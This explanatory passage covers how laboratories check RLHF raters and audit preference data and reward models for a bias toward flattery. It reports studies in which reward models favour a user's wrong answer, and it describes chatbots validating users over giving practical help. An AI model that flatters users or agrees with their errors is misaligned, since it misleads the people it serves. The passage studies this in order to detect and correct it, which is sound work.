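Laboratories usually check a rater by comparing her choices with a colleague's, with known right answers or with her own earlier choices. These comparisons work well to detect raters who click without reading, but much less well to detect a careful rater who likes flattery, because a laboratory can't test for that until it has decided which answers are flattering.

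### Correcting agreement for luck

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. The raw figure is too generous, because two people who choose at random between two answers will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

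Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers and agree on 75. Each picks the answer shown first 60 percent of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick the first answer in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent of pairs and the second in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, so they would agree on 52 percent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

The correction for chance agreement matters most for rare faults. Suppose two raters each flag five of 100 answers as sycophantic, but flag only one answer in common. Their raw agreement is high, at 92 percent, but they would agree on 90.5 percent by chance, so kappa is only 0.16.

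In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) plan to require a kappa above 0.6 for labels with fairly definite answers, such as whether a reply opens by acknowledging the user's feelings. Preference ratings often fall below 0.6. InstructGPT's raters agreed 73 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.46 if chance agreement was 50 percent. Some of the disagreement was probably legitimate, since people want different things from an answer.

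Raters can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two people who independently choose the better answer 85 percent of the time will agree on about 75 percent of pairs, but so will two who choose the worse answer that often. If both always choose the more flattering answer, they agree on every pair and their kappa is 1.

### Gold items

A gold item is an item with a known right answer, mixed into a rater's ordinary work as a test. It avoids the problem of shared taste as long as the person who wrote the answer key doesn't share the raters' taste.

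A short set of gold items is as unreliable as a short entrance test. Suppose the pass mark is 8 out of 10. For a rater who is right 70 percent of the time, adding up the chances of getting exactly 8, 9 or 10 right gives

$$\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{10-k} \approx 0.38$$

So she passes about 38 percent of the time. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time passes about 93 percent of the time. Keeping the pass mark at 80 percent and lengthening the test separates them much better:

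| Pass mark | Passes if right 70% of the time | Passes if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 93% |
| 16 of 20 | 24% | 96% |
| 40 of 50 | 8% | 99% |
| 80 of 100 | 2% | over 99% |

A laboratory can spread a long test over several weeks, but if it drops anyone who fails a single weekly ten-item test, it will lose a quarter of the raters who are right 90 percent of the time within four weeks. If it instead pools the four tests and requires 32 correct answers out of 40, it will reject fewer than 2 percent of those raters and pass only 11 percent of those who are right 70 percent of the time.

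*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a gold item for preference data needs a nearly certain answer and should look like the rest of the work. If careful people would split evenly over a pair, a laboratory can't judge a rater's effort from a "wrong" choice. If the item stands out, raters can concentrate on it and put little effort into everything else. The paper recommends a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred, because a small set is easier for raters to beat.

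To find suitable items cheaply, the researchers picked the pairs on which a reward model was most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded human choice on more than 90 percent of the most confident tenth of pairs.

They then ran an experiment with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Some gold items were ordinary-looking pairs chosen by this method. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check in surveys. The researchers compared people who got every gold item right with people who missed at least one. The two groups differed more in their accuracy on the remaining work when the gold items were ordinary-looking pairs, so those items were better at identifying good raters. The study was small, but the result is unsurprising, since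 anyone who reads the item can follow an instruction to click the first option.

This way of choosing gold items is risky when the fault is sycophancy. A reward model that has learned to favor flattery may choose a flattering answer with high confidence, and the laboratory would then be testing raters against wrong answers. It couldn't detect this from the 90 percent match, because the human choices may favor flattery too. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts filter the model's candidates, and a laboratory can't safely skip that step for sycophancy.

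Gold items also tend to be easy, because their answers must be certain. A rater who knows that lightning can strike twice may still miss the unpaid rent in a café plan. A perfect score on gold items is good evidence that she pays attention, but weaker evidence that she can detect subtle flattery.

### Asking an expert, or asking twice

Many comparisons have no certain answer, so gold items can't cover all of a rater's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of the gold-item study's five authors, examines two other checks. It models a rater who judges a share $\eta$ of her comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. When she is careful, she chooses as a randomly drawn member of the public would.

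The standard check is to have an expert judge a sample of the same pairs. In this model, the chance that the rater and the expert agree on a pair is

$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a careful rater prefers answer A, and $q$ is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.95, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert about 90 percent of the time, and a rater who always flips a coin agrees 50 percent of the time. If both are 0.6, the careful rater agrees only 52 percent of the time. An expert would have to check several thousand pairs like that to tell the two raters apart with confidence.

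Real data contain many close calls. The researchers calculated how many ratings an idealized expert, who knew exactly how the public would split on every pair, would have to check to assess one rater. The number was between 100 and 500 for three of the four public datasets they examined. If each rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week and the company assesses her weekly, the experts would redo a large part of the work. The company could hire the experts as raters instead, but it would then need someone to check them.

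Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing each rater some of the same comparisons twice. The chance that she gives the same answer both times is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

Here $\delta/2$ is the share of repeats on which a careful rater changes her mind. If $\delta = 0.1$, then in 100 repeats a fully careful rater would match herself about 95 times, a rater who is careless on a fifth of the work about 86 times, and one who always flips a coin about 50 times. The check doesn't need an expert, and it works even if the rater's tastes are unusual.

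In the researchers' calculations, repeats beat the expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the closest calls. But they used assumed values of $\delta$, and the advantage depends on $\delta$ being small. A small $\delta$ is least plausible for close calls, where a careful person might well choose differently from one day to the next.

A rater can also be consistently wrong. If she always picks the answer on the left, the laboratory can catch her by swapping the order when it repeats the comparison. But if she always picks the more flattering answer, she will choose the same one both times and score 100 percent for consistency. Repeats are therefore an inexpensive way to catch carelessness, but they don't detect a steady preference for flattery.

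### Paying for what the check measures

A laboratory that can measure the quality of a rater's work can base pay on it. Both studies use a principal-agent model, the standard economic account of an employer who can't observe how hard someone works. In this model, the laboratory chooses a contract, and the rater then weighs the pay against the effort.

One simple contract adds a bonus to base pay if the rater passes a check. For a good rater whose effort stays the same, the risk of failing falls exponentially as the test gets longer. But Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a rater who knows the test is accurate can ease off until she is only just above the pass mark. In their model, her margin above the pass mark shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, where $n$ is the number of test items, so going from 100 items to 400 would cut it by about 43 percent. Because a longer test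 makes it safer to do the minimum, the laboratory has to set the pass mark at the quality it wants.

The alternative is a linear contract, in which pay rises steadily with the measured score. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far each contract leaves the laboratory short of an ideal case in which it can see quality directly. With $n$ checked items, the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with a bonus and as $1/n$ with linear pay. Going from 100 checked items to 400 would leave about 44 percent of the original shortfall with the bonus and 25 percent with linear pay. These rates leave out constant factors, so they don't show which contract is better for a given test. They also come from proofs about rational raters, and nobody has yet reported trying both contracts on a laboratory's workforce.

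Either contract rewards whatever the check measures. If the bonus depends on self-consistency, raters can earn it most easily by following a simple rule such as "pick the longer answer". If it depends on gold items whose answer key wrongly favors flattery, the laboratory is paying raters to favor it too. Bonuses also can't correct errors that raters don't notice, as Wen and colleagues found when they paid evaluators for accuracy.

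Paying raters to admit ignorance might be a better way to discourage sycophancy. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite work by Shah and Zhou on payment schemes that encourage workers to skip questions they don't feel confident answering. A rater who has to guess about an unfamiliar claim may well judge it by its tone, so it's worth paying her a little to skip it.

### Judging users who can't be tested

None of these checks works on ordinary users. They write their own prompts, so a company can't insert gold items, and it can hardly ask them to judge the same answers twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes another way to check users when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks which is better.

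Their idea is to generate the two answers with models of unequal quality. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answer more often, while users who click at random will choose each model equally often. The probability that a user picks the stronger model is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is now the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive person would prefer the stronger model.

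Suppose that $\mu = 0.74$, the value for one pair of models the researchers tested, and that 80 percent of users are attentive ($\eta = 0.98$) and the rest are casual ($\eta = 0.2$). Attentive users will pick the stronger model about 74 percent of the time and casual users about 55 percent. By Bayes' rule, a user who picks it in 35 of 50 comparisons has a 97 percent chance of being attentive. For a user who picks it in 30 of 50, the chance is 38 percent.

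A real company doesn't know how many users are casual, or how casual they are. Cai and Li estimate both with expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm that starts with a guess and works out how attentive each user would probably be if the guess were right. It uses those results to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The company keeps the ratings of users who seem attentive enough and discards the rest.

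The method needs a value for $\mu$. If a user picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time, she could be fully attentive with $\mu = 0.6$ or mostly guessing with $\mu = 1$, and the company can't tell which from her clicks alone. The researchers suggest that engineers or language experts estimate $\mu$ by judging a few tens of comparisons. The simple version also assumes $\mu$ is the same for everyone. A user who mostly asks about subjects where the weaker model does better would look careless, so the company may need to group users by what they ask about.

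Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users whose attentive choices came from a reward model and whose other choices were random. Most experiments had 400 users who each made 50 comparisons. The researchers kept the 80 percent who seemed most attentive and trained a chatbot directly on their choices. Without filtering, the trained chatbot beat its original version in 58 to 67 percent of comparisons, depending on the setup. Filtering raised that by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and casual users then behaved alike.

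It isn't clear how well this would work on real people, who don't simply follow a reward model's judgment some of the time and choose at random the rest. And if the stronger model is also the more flattering one, users who love flattery will choose it most consistently, so the method will rate them as the most attentive people in the data. A company that compared an old model with a new, more sycophantic one could end up keeping the ratings it should distrust.

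### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

Paid raters can cheat by using AI to do their work, which most of these checks weren't designed to catch. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 22) that companies working for OpenAI had fired several contractors for using AI, citing leaked documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. One document put the workforce on some projects at more than 10,000. One contractor claimed that people use AI "all the time" and that it's the surest way to get fired, but no published figure shows how common it is.

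If a rater asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its choice, the laboratory records the chatbot's output as human judgment. If that chatbot is sycophantic, the next model trained on these ratings may learn to be sycophantic too.

Other contractors review the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive words, frequent em dashes and very fast completion. An internal document bars these reviewers from using Grammarly, AI translation or AI detectors, which it calls unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue. They may not tell contractors why they are suspected, because that would help them hide AI use.

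The distrust of detectors is sensible, but human reviewers raise false alarms too. For example, if 500 of 10,000 contractors used AI, and reviewers caught 80 percent of them but wrongly suspected 5 percent of everyone else, they would flag 400 guilty contractors and 475 innocent ones. A contractor who never learns the evidence against her can't explain that she has always written with dashes, so a fair process would at least let her talk through some of her recent ratings before anyone dismisses her.

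Style clues also work only on written critiques. A rater who asks a chatbot for a verdict and clicks the matching button leaves no text to inspect. She may do well on gold items, because chatbots correctly answer questions such as whether antibiotics cure colds, and on repeats, because a chatbot will often give the same verdict twice. A laboratory that relied on those scores alone might rank her among its best raters.

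Mercor, which hires contractors for this work, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms broke this rule. *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, International Business Times Australia's summary of the report, says OpenAI gave no detailed public reply. One dismissed contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" and described the work as joyless.

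Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating, but added that "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse" (quoted in International Business Times Australia).

The amplification formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose 60 percent of careful raters prefer an honest answer to a flattering one, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either. With $\beta = 10$, about 2 percent of its answers are flattering after training. If a tenth of the raters choose at random, that share rises only to about 3 percent. But if a tenth deliberately choose the flattering answer because it's worse, support for the honest one drops from 60 to 54 percent, and 17 percent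 of the trained chatbot's answers are flattering. One saboteur among hundreds would make almost no difference, as the contractor suspected.

Repeated items will expose a rater who chooses at random, because she will contradict herself on about half of them. A rater who always picks the worst answer will be perfectly consistent, so the laboratory needs gold items to find her.

### Pay, speed and missing expertise

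Some poor ratings come from the way companies organize the work. The clearest example is GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, whose contractors rate answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Until December 2024, these contractors could skip prompts far outside their expertise, such as a specialized question about cardiology. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, which draws on documents seen by TechCrunch, reported that GlobalLogic then passed on Google's instruction to stop skipping them.

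Android Authority quotes both versions of the rule. The old one told raters without critical expertise, for example in coding or math, to "please skip this task". The new one told them not to skip prompts that require specialized knowledge. According to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful. Google told Engadget that its raters do many kinds of tasks across its products and provide valuable feedback.

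The new rule is reasonable in that a person without medical training can still say whether an answer about heart drugs is readable. But it is very poorly suited to preventing sycophancy. A layperson understands the manner of a cardiology answer better than its content, and so may rate a reassuring falsehood above a blunt correction. The note about expertise helps only if the laboratory uses it, for example by counting the rating toward style but not accuracy.

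Time pressure tends to have the same effect. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarized a 2023 Bloomberg report about contractors at Appen and Accenture who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Some reportedly had to work very quickly and earned as little as \$14 an hour. Pay varies widely, and International Business Times Australia mentions reports of more than \$50 an hour for some recent work on ChatGPT.

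CWA, a US union for communications workers, has published testimony from people who rate Google products through suppliers. One rater at the supplier Telus described low-paid people treated as little more than ID numbers, and an anonymous evaluator at GlobalLogic complained of being treated "like a robot". A union has an interest in publishing such accounts, and unhappy workers have more reason than contented ones to speak up. The accounts are good evidence that some raters feel this way, but they don't show how many do or whether their ratings got worse.

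Paying raters per comparison can discourage them from checking facts, even if the hourly equivalent looks fair. Suppose a rater earns \$1 per comparison and needs two minutes to judge by reading alone, or four minutes if she looks up a claim. Following a rule to verify facts in every comparison would cut her earnings from \$30 an hour to \$15.

Low scores on gold items could have any of these causes, and retraining fixes few of them. Before dismissing a rater, a laboratory should find out whether she does better with more time or on subjects she knows. If she does, the problem is the laboratory's scheduling, and her replacement will probably make the same mistakes.

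### Could stress push raters in the same direction?

If tiredness makes each rater err at random, the errors mostly average out in a large dataset. But in a paper dated September 30, 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about violence or self-harm for weeks, may start to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many raters shift the same way, collecting more ratings would not remove the shift from the data.

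The arithmetic is simple. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unstressed rater prefers the comforting answer, $f$ the share of ratings made under strain, and $d$ the amount by which strain raises that probability. Across the whole dataset, the preference becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f d$$

With $p_0 = 0.5$, $f = 0.2$ and $d = 0.15$, it rises to 0.53, and the reward gap goes from zero to about 0.12. By the amplification formula, even this small gap produces comforting answers 77 percent of the time at $\beta = 10$. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured $f$ or $d$ among raters.

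Raters who share a supplier, a schedule and a stream of upsetting prompts may also make correlated judgments. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure, though it doesn't change its size. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. Checking raters against one another wouldn't reveal the shift, because their judgments would be shifting together.

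Their hypothesis makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for unconditional validation grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- In the finished chatbots, the effect is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Chatbots whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected chatbots offer much more validation than practical help when a user is in distress.
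- On borderline prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, they tend to engage supportively where other chatbots would give a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters themselves, and testing it requires records that laboratories keep private. The researchers also designed an audit of chatbots' answers that outsiders can run. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers per prompt from each model. Software then measures features such as how early an answer first validates the user. One measure is $(V+1)/(R+1)$, where $V$ counts the sentences that affirm the user's feelings and $R$ counts those that suggest a next step. An answer with four affirming sentences and one that suggests a next step scores 2.5.

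The researchers plan a pilot on three successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly released model, and have reported no results. They say the pilot can test only whether their measurements work. It couldn't show that stressed raters caused a pattern in the model's answers, partly because GPT-4o, not people, supplied the preference ratings for newly generated comparisons in Tülu's training. A company might also make its chatbot comforting on purpose, which could produce a similar pattern.

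The evidence that raters are under strain is also indirect. Most of it comes from content moderation and safety labeling, where people look at abusive material all day. Some of those workers may also compare chatbot answers, and some comparisons involve distressing conversations, but public sources don't show how often either happens. The proposal is plausible but so far has no direct support.

A laboratory could test whether distressing prompts affect raters' judgments without waiting for an outside audit. It could randomly assign volunteers to read either neutral or distressing prompts for a session, under ethical review and with support available, and then have everyone judge the same set of comparisons. If the group that read the distressing prompts chose unconditional validation more often, the laboratory would have a reason other than generosity to limit exposure and schedule breaks.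 If both groups made similar choices, that would be evidence against a short-term effect, but not against one that takes months to build up.

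## How can a laboratory tell whether its feedback data rewards flattery?

A dataset can reward flattery even if every rater who contributed to it passes her checks. Suppose 200 raters each judge 100 close calls, and each picks the more flattering answer 55 times. Someone flipping a coin would reach 55 or more about 18 percent of the time, so no supervisor could fairly single anyone out. But together the raters have made 20,000 comparisons, and a rate of 55 percent across that many is about 14 standard errors above an even split. (The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone produces.)

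Feedback data may also reward flattery even when raters don't prefer it. If a chatbot writes better when it agrees with people, raters who care only about good writing will favor the answers that agree. Checks on individual raters can't catch this, because each rater is doing her job properly.

A laboratory should look for patterns that favor flattery before it trains a reward model, while it can still find and correct the comparisons that produce them. Later training can amplify even a small bias.

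### Matched pairs

The most direct test is to give raters two equally accurate answers, only one of which agrees with the user, and count how often they prefer the one that agrees.

The laboratory starts with prompts in which the user takes a position, and pairs each prompt with two answers. For example, a man with eight months' savings might want to quit his job and write a novel. Both answers give the same facts about his savings and what first novels earn, but one concludes that the plan is worth the risk and the other that he should go part-time first. People who don't know the purpose of the audit then compare the answers for accuracy, length and quality of writing, and the laboratory discards pairs that they find unequal. It mixes the remaining pairs into raters' ordinary work, unmarked and in random order.

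The pairs in this design have to come from contested questions and matters of judgment. Plain factual mistakes don't work, because an answer that agrees that antibiotics cure colds can't be as accurate as one that corrects the user. The laboratory needs a separate set of items to measure how often raters accept falsehoods.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 580 of 1,000 matched pairs. If they had no preference, the standard error would be

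$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

The observed rate of 58 percent is 8 points above an even split, or about five standard errors. If the true split were even, fewer than one audit in a million would show a rate that high by chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate probably lies between 55 and 61 percent.

That calculation treats the 1,000 choices as independent. If 50 raters judged 20 pairs each, and choices by the same rater had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 1.7 times as large. The result would then be about three standard errors above an even split, which would still be unlikely to happen by chance.

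A large sample can't correct for badly matched pairs of answers. Suppose that in 320 of 1,000 pairs, the answer that agreed with the user was also noticeably better written, and raters chose it in three quarters of those. If they split evenly on the other 680, the agreeing answer would win 240 + 340 = 580 times, even though agreement had no effect on the raters' choices.

An audit that finds no bias may have been too small to detect it. If the true rate were 52 percent, an audit of 1,000 pairs would often fail to distinguish it from 50 percent. Under the amplification formula, that 52 percent would still become 69 percent at $\beta = 10$, so a laboratory that wants to rule out small biases needs several thousand pairs.

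### Swapping the user's opinion

A laboratory can avoid much of the matching problem by keeping both answers fixed and changing only the user's opinion. *SWAY* (2026), which presents a way to measure sycophancy in language models, gives the reasoning behind such tests. Calling a model sycophantic means claiming that it would have answered differently if the user had taken a different stance on the same content, so a test of that claim should change only the stance.

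The same reasoning works for raters. Take a user who asks whether to pay off a loan early or put the money in a pension. The laboratory writes one answer in favor of each option, then two versions of the prompt that differ only in which option the user says he is leaning toward. It gives the two versions to different raters, because anyone who saw both would notice the change and might try to be consistent. These invented results show how to read the outcome:

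| | User leans toward loan | User leans toward pension | Agreeing answer wins, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters reward agreement | 66% choose the loan answer | 50% choose the loan answer | 58% |
| Raters just like the loan answer | 58% choose the loan answer | 58% choose the loan answer | 50% |

In the second row, the loan answer may be better written or give better advice, but the user's opinion makes no difference. If the user had leaned toward the loan in every matched pair, the result would have been 58 percent, which would have wrongly suggested that the data rewards flattery.

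The added opinion should not include new evidence. *SWAY* distinguishes a model that changes its answer because of a good argument, which is rational, from one that gives in to a user who merely sounds certain. "I'm sure the loan is the better choice" is a fair addition, but "my loan charges 19 percent interest" is a reason to change the advice. The swap also makes little sense when the answer should depend on the user's taste, as in choosing between two films.

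*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) screened its questions before testing whether a wrong opinion changed a model's answer. The researchers kept only the multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly both before and after they swapped the options. A later change of answer was therefore unlikely to come from ignorance or from a habit of picking the first option. A laboratory could screen items for raters in a similar way, though it would lose the hard questions, on which raters may be easiest to sway. All three models tested yielded to the wrong opinion more often when it came up over several rounds of conversation than when the user stated it once. An audit that uses only one-sentence opinions may therefore underestimate the problem in long chats.

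Even if preferences reverse cleanly when the user's stated opinion does, the cause may not be flattery. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that language models also move toward answers attributed to other sources, especially sources described as accurate. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers, the models chose the outside source's answer more often. An auditor can check for this with a third version of the prompt that attributes the same opinion to a magazine article, for example. If preferences shift just as far, the problem is too much trust in whatever the prompt claims, which a rule against pleasing the user would not address. It remains an open question whether human raters behave the same way.

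### Testing the reward model

Once the laboratory has trained a reward model, it can repeat both audits on the same pairs. It records which answer gets the higher score, then changes the user's opinion and scores both answers again. This takes no human labor, so the laboratory can test far more pairs.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran such a test on five publicly available reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking. They used questions with known answers from four collections covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a right or wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt. The table shows how often each model preferred the answer the user had suggested.

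| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

The first column should be zero, because each model had ranked the right answer first before the user gave an opinion. AllenAI-Llama-8B would have looked like the best of the five if the researchers had tested only users who were right. DeBERTa dropped the correct answer 40 percent of the time even when the user endorsed it, so much of its 63 percent probably reflects general instability rather than a tendency to agree with the user.

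The questions were exam-style, and laboratories' private reward models may do better or worse. Still, the four newer models are recent and well regarded, so the results suggest that careful data collection has not solved the problem.

Comparing the reward model with the raters also helps to find the cause. If raters choose the answer that agrees with the user in 50 percent of matched pairs but the reward model scores it higher in 60 percent, the model has learned something the raters didn't intend. Perhaps most users in the training data were right, and the model learned to favor agreement in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspected it might. Retraining the raters would then help little, and the laboratory would need more examples of users who are wrong.

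Fein and colleagues also found that putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. A chatbot that corrects a user politely and tentatively may therefore lose to one that agrees with confidence. An auditor should vary confidence and agreement separately to avoid confusing their effects.

### Looking without a suspect

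All of these audits test for a fault that someone already suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that finds patterns in preference data without requiring anyone to specify them in advance.

Their software represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to summarize these differences using 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". Another model labels 300 more pairs using that description, and the researchers keep the feature only if the labels match the feature well enough. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when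 the two answers are equally long.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. These included HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, as well as PRISM, in which people discussed contentious topics with 21 models, and a Reddit dataset that uses upvotes as ratings. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
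| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 |
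| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

The datasets differ sharply on refusals. Chatbot Arena's visitors tended to vote against them even when the other answer was sexual or toxic, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred answers that turned down violent or illegal requests. The datasets also differ on tone. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, and an informal style was the biggest handicap in PRISM. Laboratories often combine several datasets to train one model, so they may be unknowingly training it on contradictory preferences.

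The result closest to sycophancy is that answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms did better on Reddit and worse in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's raters may have wanted reassurance, but another result from the same dataset shows why such a guess needs checking. Answers that mentioned environmental sustainability lost by 34 points there, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that the environmental advice was mostly irrelevant. For example, someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event was lectured about thrift shopping.

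The method may fail to list flattery even when a laboratory's data rewards it, for three reasons. It derives its features from the answers alone, but detecting agreement requires comparing an answer with what the user said. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where agreement with a user's mistake is easiest to identify. Finally, the features explain some datasets much better than others. They achieved 93 percent of a reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF.

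Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, offer a free toolkit that takes a different route. It builds on *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), a method that uses language models to turn preference data into written principles that people can inspect for bias. The toolkit can search for new traits this way, but its main results come from a fixed list of traits drawn from earlier research. For each trait, an AI grader marks which of the two answers shows more of it, and the software compares those marks with the human choices:

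$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Strength is Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) multiplied by relevance, the share of pairs in which the grader saw a difference. Suppose the grader finds one answer more flattering in 400 of 1,000 pairs, and people chose that answer in 240 of the 400. Agreement is 60 percent, against 50 percent expected by chance, so kappa is 0.2. Relevance is 0.4, so strength is 0.08.

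In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, the most rewarded traits were structured formatting (0.17), verbosity (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confident statements (0.10). Responses that were concise, had an avoidant tone, admitted uncertainty or refused the request did worse than average. PRISM's raters had similar preferences but liked more polite and less casual language.

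Agreement with the user isn't among those five traits, but it may be almost as strong. When chance agreement is 50 percent, a trait's strength equals the share of pairs in which it won minus the share in which it lost. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this difference for agreement with the user on Chatbot Arena and found 8.6 percentage points, a strength of about 0.09. The comparison is only rough because the samples and graders differ.

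Because strength depends on relevance, it can also hide a rare but severe fault. If flattery appeared in only 5 percent of pairs and raters preferred the flattering response in 90 percent of those, its strength would be just 0.04. An auditor should check kappa separately for any trait that worries her.

The toolkit also compared experts with other raters on MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each conversation. Experts rewarded verbosity less (0.30 to 0.32) than non-experts (0.37) or GPT-4 Turbo (0.38). All the raters favored verbosity, so hiring experts would have weakened this bias without removing it.

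### Random mistakes and shared ones

A laboratory that finds errors in its data needs to know how much they matter. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* by deliberately adding errors. They cite an estimate that 19 to 37 percent of crowdworkers' choices are wrong by a standard such as expert judgment. They trained a chatbot and a summarizer, both small and now very outdated models, on preferences with error rates of up to 50 percent. They used a larger "gold" reward model to define the right choice in each pair, and later to judge whether training had improved the models' answers.

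When the error rate was below 30 percent, raising it by ten points lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even at a 45 percent error rate, the trained model won more than half the time.

These results apply to mistakes that raters don't share. The experiment tested random flips, mistakes concentrated on close calls, and mistakes from a scorer with random errors. All three did similar harm, and none pushed consistently toward one kind of answer. The gold model had learned from human preferences, so if the people who supplied them liked flattery, the experiment would have counted a preference for flattery as correct.

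The difference is easy to see in a formula. If raters would choose the honest answer with probability $p$, and a share $n$ of their choices get flipped at random, the recorded rate is

$$p' = \frac{1}{2} + (1-2n)\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 0.2$, random errors lower the rate to 56 percent, and more data won't bring it back to 60. But random errors can't turn a majority for honesty into a majority for flattery unless they flip more than half the choices. A shared bias can reverse the majority more easily. If a fifth of the choices went to the flattering answer regardless of merit, raters would choose the honest answer only 48 percent of the time, and a bigger dataset would make the laboratory more confident in the wrong conclusion.

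Movva and colleagues measured the damage from a shared bias by training a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and testing it on a public benchmark. The model picked the right answer on 8.9 percent of the safety questions, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. They then found the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest signs that a refusal was compared with unsafe content, and switched the winner and loser. After retraining, the model's safety accuracy rose to 46.2 percent, while its other scores hardly changed.

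The votes came from two releases with roughly 240,000 comparisons before the researchers filtered them, so a small part of the data caused much of the harm. The problem did not show up in scores outside safety. A biased minority of comparisons about flattery could be just as hard to notice, though nobody has run the equivalent experiment.

### Repairing the data

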